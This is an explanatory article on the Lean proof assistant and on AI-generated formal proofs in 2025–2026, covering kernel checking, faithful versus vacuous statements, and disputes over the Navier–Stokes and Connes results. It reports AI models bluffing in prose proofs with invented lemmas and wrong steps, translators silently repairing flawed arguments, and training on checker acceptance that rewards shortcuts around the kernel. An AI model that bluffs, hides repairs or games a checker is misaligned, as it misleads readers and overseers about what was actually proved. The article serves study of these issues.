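Lean rejects every form of unjustified step that graders found in the ordinary-language proofs. It accepts a theorem only if its kernel, a small core program, can trace each inference back to axioms, definitions and theorems already proved. This guarantee covers only the statement as written in Lean. Until 2025, most proofs took too much work to write in Lean. By November 2026, AI systems were writing Lean proofs of some of the most famous results in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis.

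### How Lean checks a proof

The fact that two odd numbers have an even sum looks like this in Lean. The text after each pair of dashes is a comment, which Lean ignores.

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_odds (m n : ℤ) (hm : Odd m) (hn : Odd n) : Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm    -- ha : m = 2 * a + 1
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn    -- hb : n = 2 * b + 1
  use a + b + 1           -- new goal: m + n = a + b + 1 + (a + b + 1)
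  omega                   -- proves this equation from ha and hb
```

The opening line loads Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, which defines "odd" and "even". In the theorem line, m and n are whole numbers, `hm` and `hn` label the assumptions that they are odd, and `Even (m + n)` is the claim. Lean turns the claim into a goal, a statement that still needs a proof, and keeps a list of the remaining goals.

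The indented lines are tactics, commands that reduce a goal to simpler ones or finish it. The two `obtain` lines replace "m is odd" and "n is odd" with equations. The `use` line supplies a number whose double should be m + n, so the goal becomes an equation. `omega`, an automatic procedure for whole-number arithmetic, proves it, and no goals remain.

Tactics are ordinary programs and can have faults, so Lean doesn't rely on them. They build a proof term, a complete record of the inferences, and the kernel checks it against the statement using fixed logical rules. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lecture 14*, call this design a natural fit for AI because the kernel that must be trusted can be small, and it can check proof terms from any source. A language model can write tactics by guesswork, and a wrong guess only wastes time. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, notes in *Lean* that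 anyone can also export a Lean proof and check it with a separate program.

In Lean, an author can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. Lean gives a warning but treats the goal as proved, so that work on the rest can continue. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, a `sorry` left in one lemma means that Lean also accepts every result that depends on that lemma. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used in its lemmas. A missing proof appears in that list as `sorryAx`, according to the university lecture *Introduction to Lean*.

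A finished Lean proof normally depends on at most three standard axioms. `propext` makes logically equivalent statements equal. `Quot.sound` lets an author treat equivalent objects, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, as a single object. `Classical.choice` is a form of the axiom of choice. Comparator, a checking tool in Lean's package registry, Reservoir, permits exactly these three in its example settings. It takes one file with the intended statement and another with the proof. According to its description on Ecosyste.ms, it checks that both files state the same theorem and that the proof uses only permitted axioms, then runs the proof through the kernel again.

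### "By symmetry" in Lean

Lean's `wlog` tactic, short for "without loss of generality", lets the author assume a convenient case but adds the goal of deriving all the other cases from it. The following lines translate the false proof of the cyclic inequality, which began "By symmetry, assume a ≥ b ≥ c".

```lean
example (a b c : ℝ) :
    a^2*b + b^2*c + c^2*a ≥ a*b^2 + b*c^2 + c*a^2 := by
  wlog h : a ≥ b ∧ b ≥ c with ordered  -- "By symmetry, assume a ≥ b ≥ c."
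  · -- Goal 1: derive the other orders from the ordered case.
    by_cases k : b ≥ a ∧ a ≥ c         -- take the order b ≥ a ≥ c
    · linarith [ordered b a c k]       -- ERROR: Lean cannot prove this goal
    · sorry                            -- remaining orders, left open here
  · -- Goal 2: prove the ordered case. This part is correct.
    obtain ⟨h₁, h₂⟩ := h
    have p : 0 ≤ (a - b) * (b - c) * (a - c) :=
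      mul_nonneg (mul_nonneg (by linarith) (by linarith)) (by linarith)
    nlinarith [p]
```

Goal 2 contains everything that the prose version proved, and Lean accepts it. The error is in Goal 1, which the prose version covered with the words "by symmetry". The expression `ordered b a c k` is the ordered case with a and b swapped, and it gives

b²a + a²c + c²b ≥ ba² + ac² + cb².

This is the required inequality with its two sides exchanged. The tactic `linarith` tries to derive the goal by adding up known inequalities, and it fails. No other tactic could succeed, because the inequality is false for numbers in this order, such as a = 1, b = 2 and c = 0. The same line would work in a proof of Schur's inequality, which is symmetric.

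### What happens to the other bluffs

In Lean, an author can't justify a step by writing "clearly". The closest option is to call an automatic tactic such as `omega` or `linarith`, which searches for a proof of the step. If the tactic finds one, the kernel checks it. If not, the step stays unproved and Lean reports an error.

A formal proof checker doesn't accept a few checked cases as proof of a general claim, because a theorem about some numbers is a different statement from a theorem about all of them. Lean can confirm by calculation that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n below 40, but the resulting theorem includes the condition n < 40, so it can't be used for larger n. To prove that 8 divides 9ⁿ − 1 for every n, an author can use the tactic `induction`, which creates one goal for the starting value and another for the step from n to n + 1. A solution that only computes the values for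 n = 1, 2 and 3 (8, 80 and 728) would leave the second goal unproved.

A lemma needs a proof in the author's own files or in a library. Citing the "Fair Partition Lemma" that Gemini 2.5 Pro invented at the 2025 USAMO would produce an unknown-name error. If the model stated the lemma itself, it would have to prove it, and it could not because the lemma is false. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro would have had to prove the "Quoted Theorem" it used in First Proof's second batch, which is essentially the same task as solving the problem. An author can instead declare a lemma as a new axiom, but `#print axioms` will then list it.

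A formal proof checker also rejects a step that applies a real theorem where it doesn't fit. In Mathlib, "for almost every x" and "for every x" are different statements, so Lean would report a mismatch where ChatGPT 5.5 Pro used one for the other in its proof about the random string. To pass the checker, Momus would have had to prove that its Möbius band meets the conditions of Schwartz's theorem.

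Lean rejects circular steps whether the proof cites its own theorem or hides the circle in a rewording. If a proof cites the theorem it is proving, Lean requires evidence that the chain of references ends, as it does in induction, where each case relies on a smaller one. A proof that takes the claim directly from itself has no such evidence. If a rewording hides the circle, the circular argument leaves a goal unproved. For example, the false proof that n is even when n² = 2m wrote n as twice m/n. To prove `Even n`, the author must supply a whole number r with n = r + r, and an ordinary fraction m/n has the wrong type. Lean's whole-number division, which rounds down, gives the right type, but the author must still prove n = m/n + m/n, which requires a real proof that n is even.

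A formal proof checker easily catches reversed inequalities and wrong sums. DeepSeek-R1 claimed that the total is at least 2 because "the total is at least 3 − S/3" and "S is at least 3", but no Lean tactic will derive that claim from those premises. Lean would reject the model's incorrect sum of fourth powers as soon as it calculated the sum. A wrong strategy, such as the attempts to show that Bob wins a game that Alice wins, never leads to a finished proof.

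Unlike a model grader, the kernel also gives the same result every time it checks the same proof. A developer can therefore train a model to write Lean proofs of correctly stated theorems by rewarding proofs the kernel accepts, without rewarding bluffs.

Lean is so strict that it also rejects harmless omissions. The remark that n² + n + 41 is always odd needs some proof, even if a tactic finds it at once. An error therefore shows only that a proof is missing. The claim may be false, true but hard to prove, or so easy that any reader would accept it without proof.

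### From competition problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In mid-2025, language models solved far fewer problems with formal proofs than with proofs in ordinary prose. Dekoninck and colleagues compared the two on PutnamBench, a collection of undergraduate competition problems with statements in Lean. The best formal model, Goedel-Prover-V2, solved under 19% of the collection. Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing prose proofs that human judges marked, got almost 83% on a subset of 114 problems. Seed-Prover, a private system that works in many steps, had reached 50% with formal proofs. The researchers had no similar multi-step system for prose, so the 50% and the 83% can't be compared directly.

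In November 2025, in the forum discussion *AI-written mathematical proofs* (Buzzard, 2025), Emily Riehl defended a proposal to require formal verification of AI-generated mathematical text, a deliberately higher standard than for human work. Timothy Chow objected that few people could meet it. Two mathematicians working with ChatGPT had just needed a "multi-day struggle" to get a Lean proof of a fact that an ordinary combinatorics paper would leave unproved. He argued that authors facing months of such work would be tempted to lie about using AI. Terence Tao expected a compromise in which authors formalize the most intricate part of a paper and take the preparatory lemmas as axioms, supported by ordinary references.

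Chow's objection became much weaker within a year because autoformalization, the translation of ordinary mathematics into formal language by AI, improved quickly. Hales (2026) describes this progress in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. In September 2025, the company Math Inc. formalized the prime number theorem, but people had to guide its system whenever it got stuck. In March 2026, the company announced a formal proof of the best way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions. But Meta's formalization of material from 26 textbooks, released in May, was full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

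A formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem followed on 4 September. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had been leading a human effort to formalize the theorem, examined the result. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he says that Claude followed a 1995 exposition of the argument by Wiles and Taylor, not the more modern proof he was formalizing. On 9 November, Anthropic said that it could now do the same job in 30 hours. For comparison, people had spent about 20 work-years on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about sphere packing in three dimensions.

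In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) reports that formalizing a paper with AI in February was far from trivial and produced extremely poor code. Within a month, he and a collaborator had nevertheless formalized two of their papers in Lean, and by November more than a dozen colleagues in his field had verified papers of their own. He found that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check that the formal versions matched his papers.

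### Who checked the proofs of November 2026?

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, places all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes a four-page note and a body of Lean code, with no paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

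One day later, the volunteers who maintain Lean's library certified the proof. Their statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reports four checks:

- The formal statement was already part of Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines and obtained the same exported proof.
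- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement and not some other one.
- Lean's kernel and several other checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

Nobody had to read the argument for the checker to certify it. At the speed of First Proof's referees in June, reading 250,000 pages once would take more than 10,000 working days. The certificate settles whether the hypothesis is true but doesn't explain why, so mathematicians now have to extract the ideas from the code.

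Torres reports that on the day of the certificate, Ravi Vakil posted a human-written proof of the same hypothesis, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo. The draft had no Lean certificate, and within hours readers using AI models were reporting problems in it.

A claimed proof of VP ≠ VNP came three days after the Riemann proof. The conjecture, which dates from 1979, implies that certain polynomials cannot be computed efficiently using additions and multiplications. Late on 23 November, Anthropic posted a 70-page paper by an internal version of Claude, along with about 73,000 lines of Lean in 324 files, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. OpenAI's proof followed 3 hours and 47 minutes later, with 440,000 lines, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

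Lean had checked the inferences before either paper had a human referee. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, notes that no mathematician had yet read all of Anthropic's proof, and that the two companies' arguments share some ideas but differ at key points. For a reader worried about bluffs, the lack of a referee matters less here than it would for a prose proof. People still had to check mainly whether the formal statement and its definitions match the conjecture.

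### What limits coverage

A formal proof can begin only when Lean has definitions for everything in the statement. By Hales's count, Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. It covers most undergraduate mathematics and much of what graduate students learn, but research often goes beyond it. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives the example of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry. A proposed formal version of the statement alone needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The Riemann hypothesis was a convenient case because its statement was already in Mathlib.

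A proof may also need theories that don't appear in the theorem's statement. To prove Fermat's Last Theorem, Claude had to develop several advanced parts of number theory in Lean. In an ordinary paper, a mathematician would cite that background in a line or two.

Formal proofs used to require mainly human labour. Thakker (2026), in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs*, contrasts an older estimate of 40 hours per textbook page with the 17 hours that OpenAI's system took in September to verify a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Formal proofs now rely more on computing power, both to write them and to check them. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic lent him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

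The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. In Computational Complexity (2026), Lance Fortnow wrote that he suspected the factor is very large in his field, theoretical computer science, and that this was why so few of its theorems had formal proofs. Two months later, there were two formal proofs of VP ≠ VNP.

| Result | Ordinary-language text | Lean text |
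|---|---|---|
| VP ≠ VNP (Anthropic) | 70 pages | 73,000 lines |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 129 pages by Wiles, plus the work they rely on | 13 million lines |
| Riemann hypothesis | More than 250,000 pages, not released | 17 million lines |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Thousands of journal pages | 43.1 million lines |

Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP has about 1,000 lines of Lean per page. Fermat's Last Theorem has about 100,000 lines per page, mainly because the Lean version includes background that Wiles could cite. AI systems also write more Lean than necessary. Math Inc.'s sphere-packing proof had about 500,000 lines at first, and pruning reduced it to about 200,000.

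Some specialists don't want coverage to grow as fast as it could. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large, coordinated effort but warn that a careless one would probably do lasting damage. Joseph Myers had given one reason in the 2025 forum discussion, which was that an AI system might write a thousand proofs using an awkward definition without pointing out that a better one would have simplified them all. Later authors would then have to build on the awkward definition.

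### Using Lean to find gaps in ordinary proofs

Formalization can expose gaps in long-accepted work. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which describe symmetry mathematically. In November 2026, the company Axiom announced a complete Lean proof that follows the original papers, and it reported 96 errors in 47 of them. Quanta Magazine describes these errors as minor and correctable. However, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues also found an issue in a published argument for one of the main steps, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and worked around it with a different argument.

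Mathematicians can use Lean in the same way while still writing. Taylor says a typical paper of more than 100 pages in his field, differential equations, divides into five or six largely separate parts that must fit together at the end. He formalizes parts as "checkpoints", which lets him take bigger risks in the rest.

LeanSide (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) checks ordinary proofs by students who don't know Lean. The student types a proof or uploads a photo of one, and language models split the text into its smallest claims and translate them into Lean. The system marks each claim in green if Lean can verify it, or in yellow with an explanation if not. The student gets a separate message when every written step is correct but the proof stops short of its conclusion. The system also warns about large jumps, which are steps that Lean has verified but that the student could justify further.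 An instructor can decide which intermediate steps a course requires, since a proof that Lean can complete may still leave out the step that the exercise is meant to teach. The team tried the system with 23 participants alongside a university course.

The main difficulty in checking a prose proof by translating it into Lean is that a capable translator may repair the proof without reporting the change. Archon, a research system described in Vozpópuli, turns an ordinary argument into a Lean project and fills in the steps the author left implicit. This helps someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true. But if the author wrote "clearly" at the hardest step and Archon supplies the missing argument, the Lean proof will be sound while the prose still contains the bluff. LeanSide's designers therefore count silent repair as a failure, and they show students a plain-language version of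 what Lean checked next to what they wrote.

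## What can still be wrong after a formal check?

A formal proof normally accompanies a problem in ordinary language, and often a written proof as well. Anyone who hears that Lean has checked a result can therefore ask three questions:

- Does the code prove the formal statement?
- Does the formal statement mean the same as the original problem?
- Does the formal proof follow the argument in the written proof?

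Lean's kernel determines whether the code proves the formal statement, but it cannot check whether the code means the same as the original text. A formalization that does is called faithful. If the formal statement is unfaithful, the theorem can be correct without establishing the original claim. If the statement is faithful but the formal proof uses a different argument, the theorem still holds, but the check does not support the written argument, which may contain a bluff.

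### Correct theorems that prove nothing useful

Lean doesn't check whether a theorem's name matches its content. Lecture notes from VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi, give a faulty formal version of the fact that every prime above 2 is odd, named `primes_are_odd`. It assumes that p is prime and that p = 4, when the second assumption should be that p is greater than 2. No number meets both assumptions, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepts the theorem. Lean would also accept a proof from the same assumptions that p is divisible by 7.

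A milder fault is an extra assumption that some numbers do meet. If the theorem also assumed p < 100, it would be true and meaningful but would cover only 24 primes.

Errors in definitions are harder to see, because the theorem itself can look right. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 5 and 7, and the twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many of these pairs. The following code has one wrong digit.

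```lean
import Mathlib

def TwinPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop :=
  2 < p ∧ p.Prime ∧ (p + 1).Prime      -- the 1 should be a 2

theorem no_twins (p : ℕ) : ¬ TwinPrime p := by
  rintro ⟨h, hp, hq⟩
  have a := hp.eq_two_or_odd           -- p is 2 or odd
  have b := hq.eq_two_or_odd           -- p + 1 is 2 or odd
  omega                                -- impossible when p > 2

theorem finitely_many_twins : {p | TwinPrime p}.Finite := by
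  simp [no_twins]
```

The last theorem appears to refute the twin prime conjecture only because it uses a faulty definition of "twin primes". One of any two consecutive numbers is even, so no p satisfies the definition, and the set of "twin primes" is finite because it is empty. Every inference in the proof is valid, so a reader can find the fault only by reading the definition.

Lean's conventions can have a similar effect. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) discusses texts that refer to "the least n" with some property without showing that any such n exists. Mathlib's function for the least element of a set of whole numbers must return a value even when the set is empty, so it returns 0. For example, a text might refer to the least n for which x + y = n has no solution in non-negative whole numbers. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always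 a solution. A Lean translation can still set the missing number to 0 and prove facts about it.

A formal statement that mistranslates the original can still be a true theorem about something else. If a translator turns "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into "there are infinitely many prime numbers", Lean will accept a correct proof of the second statement, and the output won't show that the first was intended.

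### Faulty statements of famous problems

*Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* is a public collection of formal statements of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Its maintainers publish a record of the faults they and others have found. Many were found in a September 2026 review to which Kevin Buzzard contributed.

| Problem | Fault in the formal version | Consequence |
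|---|---|---|
| P versus NP | Every problem counted as a member of NP | P ≠ NP would have been easy to prove |
| Navier–Stokes | One statement joined the official alternatives with "or" | It was provable without any fluid dynamics |
| Hodge conjecture | The geometric objects had no points | The statement was true for an empty reason |
| Yang–Mills | The definitions were not tied to Yang–Mills theory | A two-dimensional toy model met the existence statement |

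P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those whose proposed solutions it can check quickly. Computers cannot solve some problems at all. If every problem belonged to NP, these unsolvable problems would too, and since they are not in P, P ≠ NP would follow immediately.

The Navier–Stokes fault is subtler, because each part of the statement was reasonable. The equations describe fluid flow, and proving any one of four statements, (A) to (D), would solve the official problem. (A) states that every smooth initial flow in space stays smooth if no outside force acts on it. (C) states that some initial flow, under some smooth force, breaks down. If (A) is false, some flow breaks down without a force, which is an example of (C) with the force equal to zero. A standard rescaling carries the example from one viscosity to another, so "(A) or (C)" holds whether or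 not (A) is true. The maintainers removed the combined statement in June 2026, but it came back in July and they removed it again in September.

The Hodge statement also left one important map unspecified, so anyone could set the map to zero. Repairing only the missing points would have changed the statement from trivially true to false. The maintainers now mark the Hodge and Yang–Mills statements as incomplete and warn that proving them would not solve the problems.

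### How often are formal statements unfaithful?

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Compilation* that most tests of theorem-proving systems supply a fixed formal statement, whereas a system that starts from ordinary language has to write its own. These tests therefore can't show whether the system's formal statement matches the original problem.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAN-GAP*, gave six AI systems all 1,966 exercises in a graduate algebra textbook and asked for formal statements without proofs. They recorded whether the code compiled, meaning Lean accepted it as well formed. They then used Claude Opus 4.7 to judge whether each file meant the same as the exercise. The table shows four of the six systems.

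| System | Exercises with a statement that compiled | Files judged faithful | Partly faithful | Unfaithful or vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, with repeated attempts | 95.5% | 51.2% | 38.4% | 10.4% |
| GPT-5, one attempt | 44.1% | 45.1% | 46.8% | 8.1% |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B | 36.2% | 24.3% | 47.9% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 5.4% | 2.7% | 28.8% | 68.5% |

In this test, OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran on GPT-5. It received Lean's error messages and retried until the code compiled or its budget ran out. This more than doubled the share of exercises that compiled, but the share of faithful files rose only 6 percentage points. Error messages help a system fix the problems Lean can detect, which don't include missing conditions.

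All of Codex's code compiled for 1,857 exercises, but the judge considered only about 1,018 of its files faithful. So for at least 45% of those exercises, Codex produced code that compiled but no file that the judge considered faithful.

Lee and colleagues did not calibrate the judge against experts, and they use its scores to compare systems rather than to judge individual exercises. "Partly faithful" can mean that one condition is missing. The models tested are also older, since this version of GPT-5 dates from August 2025.

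Some formal versions keep the mathematics of a problem but change the task. In one exercise, the solver must find the order of each element of a group with 12 elements, which is the smallest positive number of copies of the element that add up to zero. GPT-5's formal version included the answers and required only a proof of them, which makes the exercise much easier.

梦晨 (2026), in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想*, an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, mentions an audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings. They included counterexamples, vacuous theorems and unreliable axioms, all in material that had passed Lean's check. The article doesn't give the number of statements or the number of serious findings, so the figure can't be turned into an error rate.

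The best-known large-scale failure is Meta's formalization of 26 textbooks, from May 2026, which was full of errors even though Lean had accepted about 45,000 declarations. Meta said the project had formalized 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy wrote on the Lean community's forum that he could not find a single one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry material and found that the project had proved exactly the results that Mathlib already contained. Bastounis and colleagues, who quote both comments, note that Meta's team did check for faithfulness, but mainly with other AI models.

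Experts have been much happier with later work. In November, Axiom formalized the Weil conjectures and the Stacks Project, a huge online textbook of algebraic geometry, and Quanta Magazine reports that independent experts were satisfied with the formalizations. The spring results are therefore a poor guide to the best systems at the end of 2026, and nobody seems to have published a comparable error rate for those systems.

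### The Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version

In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof, in a paper and in Lean, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. According to OpenAI's code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the Lean theorems establish alternatives (C) and (D) of the official problem. In both alternatives, for every positive viscosity, there are smooth initial data and a smooth force for which no smooth solution exists for all time. Alternative (C) concerns flows in all of space and also requires bounded energy, while (D) concerns flows that repeat in space.

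Some of the argument that followed was about the problem itself. The official wording allows an outside force, but many mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid can break down without one. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* describes the proof as seemingly eligible for the prize, but only through "a controversial loophole". The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the company will not claim the money. No formal check could have settled the argument over the force, because a perfect translation of the official problem would also allow it.

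Bastounis and colleagues raised a different objection in October. They found that passages of the paper did not match the corresponding Lean code. In Lemma 8.6, an exponent of m + 4 in the paper was m + 5 in Lean.

Their second example is an inequality that the paper numbers (10.19). It belongs to a proof that two solutions have the same velocity, and it limits the effect of the pressure at distances of about R from the centre. Let B measure the size of the difference between the two velocities in a region of that scale, and let A measure how steeply the difference varies there. C stands for a constant, which need not be the same in both versions. The paper's upper limit is

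(C/R) · [(B + 1)√B + R^(−3/4) · B^(3/4)],

while the limit in Lean is

C · [(√B + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) · B^(3/4)].

The last terms agree, because dividing R^(−3/4) by R gives R^(−7/4), but the other terms differ, because the Lean version depends on A and the paper's doesn't. Another inequality in the paper bounds B in terms of A, but recovering (10.19) from the Lean version would require a bound on A in terms of B.

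The limits differ because the two proofs use different arguments. The paper cites a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof avoids that theorem by using a simpler property of the same operators, but this brings in A. That may well be a sensible choice for someone who has to prove everything from Mathlib. But the Lean code doesn't help a reader who doubts (10.19) as printed, because it proves something else.

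Bastounis and colleagues also asked GPT-6 Astra about the inequality and got a description of the same mismatch after about three minutes. This is only weak confirmation, because their prompt already identified the inequality they suspected. The quoted lines of code are better evidence, since anyone can compare them with the paper. Neither OpenAI nor Lean's developers seem to have published a reply.

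### Two kinds of autoformalization

Bastounis and colleagues explain the mismatches by distinguishing two tasks that are both called autoformalization. In the first, the system receives a faithful formal statement and looks for any Lean proof of it, using the written proof as a guide. In the second, it has to translate the text itself, including the reasoning.

A system given the first task drafts a Lean proof, submits it to Lean and revises it until Lean accepts it. If a step in the written proof is wrong, Lean won't accept it, so the system has to find another. If the step is right but awkward to formalize, the system may replace it too. The final code doesn't record which steps the system replaced because they were wrong and which it replaced because they were awkward to formalize. LeanSide's designers count this silent repair of wrong steps as a failure.

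If the final formal statement is faithful, the Lean proof establishes breakdown for Navier–Stokes, even if Lemma 8.6 or (10.19) in the paper is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues did not audit the final statement, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Their examples show that the Lean proof can't be relied on to confirm those parts of the paper. A mathematician who wants to reuse (10.19) in another argument should therefore check it in the ordinary way.

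Based only on a preliminary look, they also expect to find substantial mistranslations in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

A Lean proof can also cover only some of a paper's results. On 4 December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing an exotic sphere, a space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture, while the six accompanying papers also claim that there are infinitely many exotic spheres. That second claim still depends on the written argument.

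### Why no program can always translate faithfully

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of translation. Their example is a two-step definition of a number, followed by an elementary remark about it.

1. Take a polynomial p in the variables n, x₁, …, xₖ with whole-number coefficients, and let N be the least n for which p = 0 has no solution in whole numbers x₁, …, xₖ.
2. Let r = 1/(N + 1).
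3. Then, obviously, (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The remark is true if N exists. If every n has a solution, N does not exist and the text refers to nothing. A faithful translator must translate the text if N exists and refuse otherwise, so it has to determine whether N exists. The theorem is that no program can do this for every polynomial when there are nine or more variables x.

The task is impossible even for a program that is given a way to solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computation ever stops. Such a program could determine, for any single n, whether a search for a solution would stop. But if every n has a solution, checking the values one at a time would never finish. No shortcut exists, because polynomial equations can encode any question of the form "Is there an input on which this program runs forever?", which is known to be harder than the halting problem.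 By adding more layers of "there is" and "for all", Bastounis and colleagues obtain versions of the task that are as far beyond the halting problem as they like. This is what they mean, precisely, by their informal claim that faithful autoformalization is harder than any computational problem.

The theorem rules out only an automatic translator that always gives an answer and is never wrong. It does not apply to a translator that may reply "I can't tell whether N exists", or to one that states the existence of N as an assumption and leaves the decision to a person, although the second has then translated a slightly different text. Human translators have no general method for such cases either. In practice, authors usually prove that the objects they define exist, and the errors in Meta's textbooks had nothing to do with undecidable equations. The theorem does not provide an estimate of how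 often a real translator will fail.

### The Connes counterexample

The other major dispute of 2026 was about the statement, not the written proof. On 1 August, OpenAI published a counterexample to a conjecture that the mathematician Alain Connes made in about 1980. It concerns groups, which are collections of operations that can be combined and undone. Each group has an associated algebraic structure called a von Neumann algebra, and different groups can have the same algebra. Connes conjectured that this never happens for groups that satisfy two conditions, called ICC and property (T). A counterexample requires two different groups that satisfy both conditions and have the same algebra. OpenAI presented such a pair, along with 37,000 lines of Lean.

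The next day, J. L. Nielsen of the University of Kansas posted a paper calling the disproof invalid. In the abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on the social network Mathstodon, Nielsen reports tracing the construction through the code, finding "two independent paths to failure" and formalizing both objections in Lean. 梦晨 gives more detail. Nielsen argued that one of the two groups satisfies neither condition, and offered three possible explanations:

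- The Lean definition of property (T) might differ from the original one.
- The proof might hold for only part of the group.
- The group in the code might not be the group that OpenAI's explanatory document describes.

The conjecture could still be true only if a formal definition doesn't match the mathematical one. If the formal theorem is about the whole group, the kernel would have rejected a proof that covered only part of it. If the code contains a different group from the document, the document is wrong, but the conjecture is still false, because any pair of groups with the required properties refutes it.

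Even with Nielsen's own Lean code, someone still has to read the definitions to find out which set of code matches the conjecture. Lean can't accept both a proof that a group is ICC and a proof that the same group isn't, under the same definition, unless Lean itself is inconsistent. If both sets of code compile without extra assumptions, they must be about different groups or use different definitions.

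Later publications support OpenAI's claim. MathWorld, an online encyclopedia of mathematics, cites the counterexample and describes an infinite family of groups that also answers a later question by Sorin Popa. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, a paper on Anthropic's website, gives an explicit pair and concludes that the conjecture is false. This result may not be independent of OpenAI's construction.

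The first group in that paper consists of all maps x ↦ Ax + v, where x and v are lists of four integers and A comes from Sp₄(ℤ), a group of 4 × 4 matrices. The ICC condition, which is easy to check for this group, requires every element except the identity to have infinitely many conjugates. A conjugate of f is the result of undoing some element g of the group, applying f and then applying g again.

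According to 梦晨, one of Nielsen's concerns was an element of OpenAI's group that is central, meaning that it commutes with everything. Such an element has only itself as a conjugate, so a group that contains one besides the identity is not ICC. Sp₄(ℤ) does have one, the matrix −I, which reverses every sign. But in the larger group, −I no longer commutes with everything. If g is the shift x ↦ x + u, the conjugate of x ↦ Ax + v is

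x ↦ Ax + v + (I − A)u.

For A = −I and v = 0 this is x ↦ −x + 2u, which is a different map for every u. The same formula gives infinitely many conjugates whenever A is not the identity matrix. If A is the identity, the map is a shift by v, and conjugating it with a matrix B gives a shift by Bv. The matrices in Sp₄(ℤ) send any nonzero v to infinitely many different vectors, so the group is ICC.

The proof of property (T) is longer, and this calculation doesn't show what Nielsen misread, if anything, in OpenAI's code. There also seems to be no published point-by-point reply to the objections. Still, given the formal proof, the encyclopedia entry and the explicit pair, the conjecture is very probably false.

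### Extra axioms, shortcuts and kernel bugs

Checking that the code really proves the formal statement also takes some care, although the checks are mostly mechanical. An author can add a false axiom, such as one stating that n² + n + 41 is always prime. This contradicts Lean's arithmetic at n = 40, and any theorem can be derived from a contradiction. The `#print axioms` command exposes such additions.

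Lean is also a programming language, so code can interfere with the check. An author can tell Lean to trust the output of a compiled program instead of having the kernel verify it, or can redefine notation so that a statement no longer means what it appears to mean. Training a system on whether Lean accepts its proofs rewards such shortcuts. The checking tool Comparator guards against them.

The kernel itself can have bugs. *Human Peer Review over Proof Assistants (2026)*, a blog post hostile to Lean, states that the current version has had several soundness bugs, which could in principle have let Lean accept a false theorem. Running the proof through several checkers written by different people in different languages reduces this risk, because a false proof would have to exploit a bug in every one. None of these precautions would have caught the wrong digit in the definition of twin primes.

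### Checking that a statement is faithful

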